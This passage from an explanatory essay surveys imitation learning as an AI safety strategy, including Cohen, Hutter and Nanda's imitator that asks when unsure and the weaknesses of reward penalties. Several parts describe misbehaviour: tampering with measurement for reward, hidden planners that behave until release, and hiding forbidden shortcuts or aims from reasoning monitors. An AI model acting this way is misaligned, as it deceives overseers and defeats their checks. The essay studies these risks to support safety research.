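Stuhlmüller and Byun see two advantages in their method. It could help with questions such as the effects of a policy over several decades, where waiting for results would take too long. It also gives a system less incentive to cheat. Developers can reward only what they can measure, and tampering with the measurement might be easier for a capable system than doing the job well.

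The method needs steps that people can understand and a system that actually uses them. The steps don't have to be ones that any particular person would take, so a literature search that no human would have the patience for could still qualify. This makes the method much less demanding than process fidelity. Breaking work into short tasks also makes demonstrations easier to collect.

The weakness of building a system from understandable steps is that developers can almost always improve its score by training all its parts together on the final result, and the parts then stop doing the jobs that people gave them. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way beat more structured ones. They hope that an advanced system built from understandable steps would itself reject changes that made it harder to understand. A commenter asked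 why its owners would keep such a rule under pressure to get better results, and suggested that reusable parts might instead survive because they are cheaper.

The AI company Conjecture proposed something similar in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). The company aimed to build "predictably boundable systems", whose limits people could know in advance, as a step towards a full solution. It shared few technical details because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. A later Conjecture page describes training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly as components, and combining them to automate real work.

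One commenter on the proposal complained that it was so disconnected from other AI work that it would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. Another thought a very different approach was worth trying because researchers mostly don't know how to make advanced AI safe. Another difficulty is that limiting each part of a system does not necessarily limit the whole. A program that writes friendly emails and one that finds out what people are worried about may each be harmless, but together they could run a fraud.

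### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Most theories of imitation assume that the learner can start again after a failure, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop this assumption. They mention a sales representative who deals with clients by email and cannot restart a relationship after a bad message. Their imitator works like this:

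1. It starts with a list of rules that the demonstrator might be following and a probability for each. Whenever she acts, it updates the probabilities.
2. It keeps every rule that still has a serious chance of being the right one. A number called α sets the threshold, and a smaller α keeps more rules.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining rules gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

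Suppose two possible rules for a radiologist's behavior remain. Under the first, she recommends a follow-up scan 90 percent of the time in a certain situation, and under the second, 60 percent. The imitator recommends a scan by itself 60 percent of the time, decides against one 10 percent of the time, and asks her the remaining 30 percent.

If the first rule is the true one, she would decide against a scan in 10 percent of such cases. With the imitator in charge, this happens in 13 percent. The imitator decides against a scan by itself in 10 percent of cases, and she decides against one in a tenth of the cases in which it asks her. In general, as long as the true rule is still on the list, the probability of an action with the imitator in charge is at most its probability with her in charge multiplied by 1 plus the probability of asking. Actions that she would never take therefore have a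 probability of zero.

This small excess could add up over many steps, so the imitator is safe in the long run only if it asks less and less often, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove it does. They also prove that the true rule stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the probability the imitator initially assigned to that rule. Finally, they prove that if a disaster would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator.

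One test of the method used an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible rules. In a run of 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 called for a recommendation, and the imitator consulted the agent an average of about 487 times. In 20 runs, no client became dissatisfied enough to quit.

The proven limits are much looser than this result. If all the rules start out equally likely, the limit on how much the imitator asks is about 10<sup>50</sup> in this example, although the measure cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The limit on disasters is equally loose, and in this example it rules out only events that the agent would practically never cause.

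Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that the main weaknesses of their method are that it needs a well-chosen α and assumes the true rule is on the list. A list that a computer could work through is unlikely to contain an exact description of a radiologist. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it. Their strongest results also assume that the world reacts to an action in the same way whether the radiologist or the imitator chooses it, which might not be true if patients trust a doctor more than a program. The radiologist also has to remain available, because the imitator may always need to ask her again.

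### Whether a good predictor resembles a person

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that a model trained to predict human writing can become much more capable than the people who wrote it, and that we should not expect it to think as they do.

He points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply 53 by 61 and write the product, 3,233, followed by the two original numbers. A model that has read only "3,233" has to factor it to predict what comes next. No person could factor the product of much larger numbers.

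He similarly argues that an actress who knows someone very well could play that person and make the same errors, but she would have to work out what the errors were and would not be prone to them herself. Some models in earlier experiments fit this description. Centaur, for example, predicted people's choices well but could recall 256 digits.

Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if models trained to do it ended up thinking like humans. Critics accept that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability, but some dispute this further inference. A commenter on his post replied that human brains also learn partly by predicting what they will sense, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky answered that he was comparing the training task with people's actual abilities, not with perfect performance.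 Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also compares AI's prediction of text with the brain's prediction of sensation, and argues that people who describe AI as merely predicting the next word are confusing different levels of description. By the same reasoning, we cannot tell from the training task alone whether a model thinks like a person.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator could be safe even if it is more capable than the people it predicts. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people terribly, and training pushes imitators to imitate well.

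Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One comes from a 2023 remark by Yudkowsky that a model able to simulate a person making plans must be able to plan. They accept that this may be true, but say that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. For example, a model could work out which emails a manager would send to get a factory built, and use the result to predict her next word, without having to send the emails.

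Another argument is that training might produce a hidden planner with its own goals, which imitates people perfectly until developers release the model. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would do nothing useful during training except not interfere with the imitation, so training should gradually remove it or put its weights to better use. They don't regard this as a decisive proof, because it depends on how developers design future models.

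The basic argument for imitation also has a gap. People's past behaviour is weak evidence about what they would do with the power to control everyone, because nobody has had that power. An imitator that had it would be outside its training data, so even a good copy would have little basis for predicting what a person would do.

### Faults, deception and rare cases

A clone trained on people's behaviour would also learn their faults, such as lying to avoid embarrassment, cutting corners when tired and favouring friends. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators are unlikely to cause human extinction, and this could be true even if imitators were often dishonest in ordinary ways. In a discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a commenter adds that people may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so their imitations may be too.

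A developer can limit the human faults an AI copies by choosing an honest and careful person to imitate. Hospitals also have ways to deal with human faults, such as having a second radiologist check important scans. But if a radiologist tends to overlook faint nodules behind the heart, two copies of that radiologist would both overlook them, so the second would add little protection. Copying several people would keep some of the variety that makes such checks work.

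Choosing the right person does not prevent errors in the copying either. Suppose that one situation in a million gives a radiologist the chance to do serious harm. She never would, but her clone does it half the time. The training penalty in such a situation is 0.69, but these situations are so rare that the average penalty rises by only about 0.0000007. Training will do little to correct the fault, and an ordinary test will probably miss it. If hospitals use the clone for 100 million scans, it will do serious harm about 50 times.

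Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed their imitator with this problem in mind. They consider raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 percent much worse than raising it from 1 percent to 2 percent, because people usually have good reasons for keeping some events extremely rare. Asking for help protects against such errors if the imitator detects its own uncertainty, but a language model that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar situation would not ask.

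Developers can also stage rare situations and record what people do. However, a radiologist may behave differently in an exercise than when a patient's life depends on her. Staging also helps only with emergencies that someone has thought of, and some of the most important situations may be ones that nobody has imagined.

### Competition from reward-based training

A safe imitator does little good if developers choose a more capable system instead. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), Christiano observed that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine learning systems. Translation programs learned to copy human translators, and speech recognition programs learned to copy human transcribers. He expected the difficulty with scaling up such techniques to be that they might stop working and developers would replace or supplement them, not that they would become dangerous.

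According to *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), developers now train all leading language models by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier model that only predicts text. The penalty keeps some of the benefits of imitation, because it discourages the model from seeking rewards through behavior that is unlikely under the earlier model.

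Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty may not restrain a very capable system. If the penalty compared the system directly with a trusted person, it would be infinite for any action she would never take. But it compares the system with a model that predicts her, and in a strange situation that model's predictions are uncertain. If the model gives such an action a probability of 1 percent, the penalty for taking it is only 4.6 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.01), and a large enough reward would outweigh that. A system trained to maximize its reward could learn to seek out strange situations, where the penalty for almost any action is small.

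Current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem could arise in practice. Their remedy is to replace the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". According to a summary of the paper, this remedy uses the earlier idea of an imitator that asks for help when uncertain. The system shouldn't take an action if, under any plausible account of the trusted person, she would not take it.

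Cohen and Hutter think governments should restrict highly capable systems that plan over the long term and treat imitators more leniently. Without such rules, a company that used only imitation would probably lose customers to one that also used rewards. A company can also move away from pure imitation gradually, for example by training an imitator only on a person's best decisions and then rewarding it for improving on them.

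In 2026, developers still use both methods. For example, Meta records its employees, and Mercor's doctors provide grades. A model trained on human text and then on such grades doesn't imitate a single original. It may also have learned from its rewards to do things that no person would do, so an argument based on human limits no longer covers all of its behavior.

Rewards affect the reasoning that models write as well as their answers. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance to make R1 reason in one language, so a developer can make reasoning more readable if it accepts such a loss. Competitors may not accept it, and the loss could grow if more capable models find ways of reasoning that don't translate easily into ordinary language.

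Training a model to write reassuring thoughts could do more harm than leaving its thoughts untidy. If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model can earn the same reward by avoiding the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. A reward for keeping to one language is less risky, because it doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

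### Which claims need a faithful copy

Some claims about safety depend on how closely a system resembles people, while others depend only on whether people can follow its reasoning.

| Claim about a system | What it requires |
|---|---|
| It will refuse whatever this person would refuse | Person fidelity, including in rare situations |
| Many copies working together will reflect this person's judgement | Person fidelity on short questions, and a sound way to combine the answers |
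| It will not try to take control of humanity, because people don't | Human-likeness, even in situations where no person has been |
| It will fail where people fail, for the same reasons | Process fidelity |
| An overseer can find a bad step and correct it | Readable reasoning that the system really uses |
| An overseer can stop a dangerous plan before the system acts | Readable reasoning that includes the plan and comes early enough |

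The first claim is only about what the system does, so in principle it doesn't require process fidelity. But nobody can test a clone in every situation. If the clone reached its decisions by the same steps as the original, developers would have more reason to expect the right response in untested situations. Otherwise, they have to rely on its past behaviour, which is weakest as evidence in the rare cases that matter most.

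The last two claims can hold for a system that is nothing like a person, and reward-based training does not rule them out. They were the main hope behind the Visible Thoughts Project and Thought Cloning. But the reasoning has to be faithful as well as readable, and a planner that hid its aims would have a strong reason to write a plausible chain of thought that omitted them.

An overseer also needs enough time and knowledge to judge what she reads. A radiologist might check a page of reasoning about one difficult scan, but she could not do so for 10,000 scans a day. She would have to read a sample or trust another program to choose which pages to show her.
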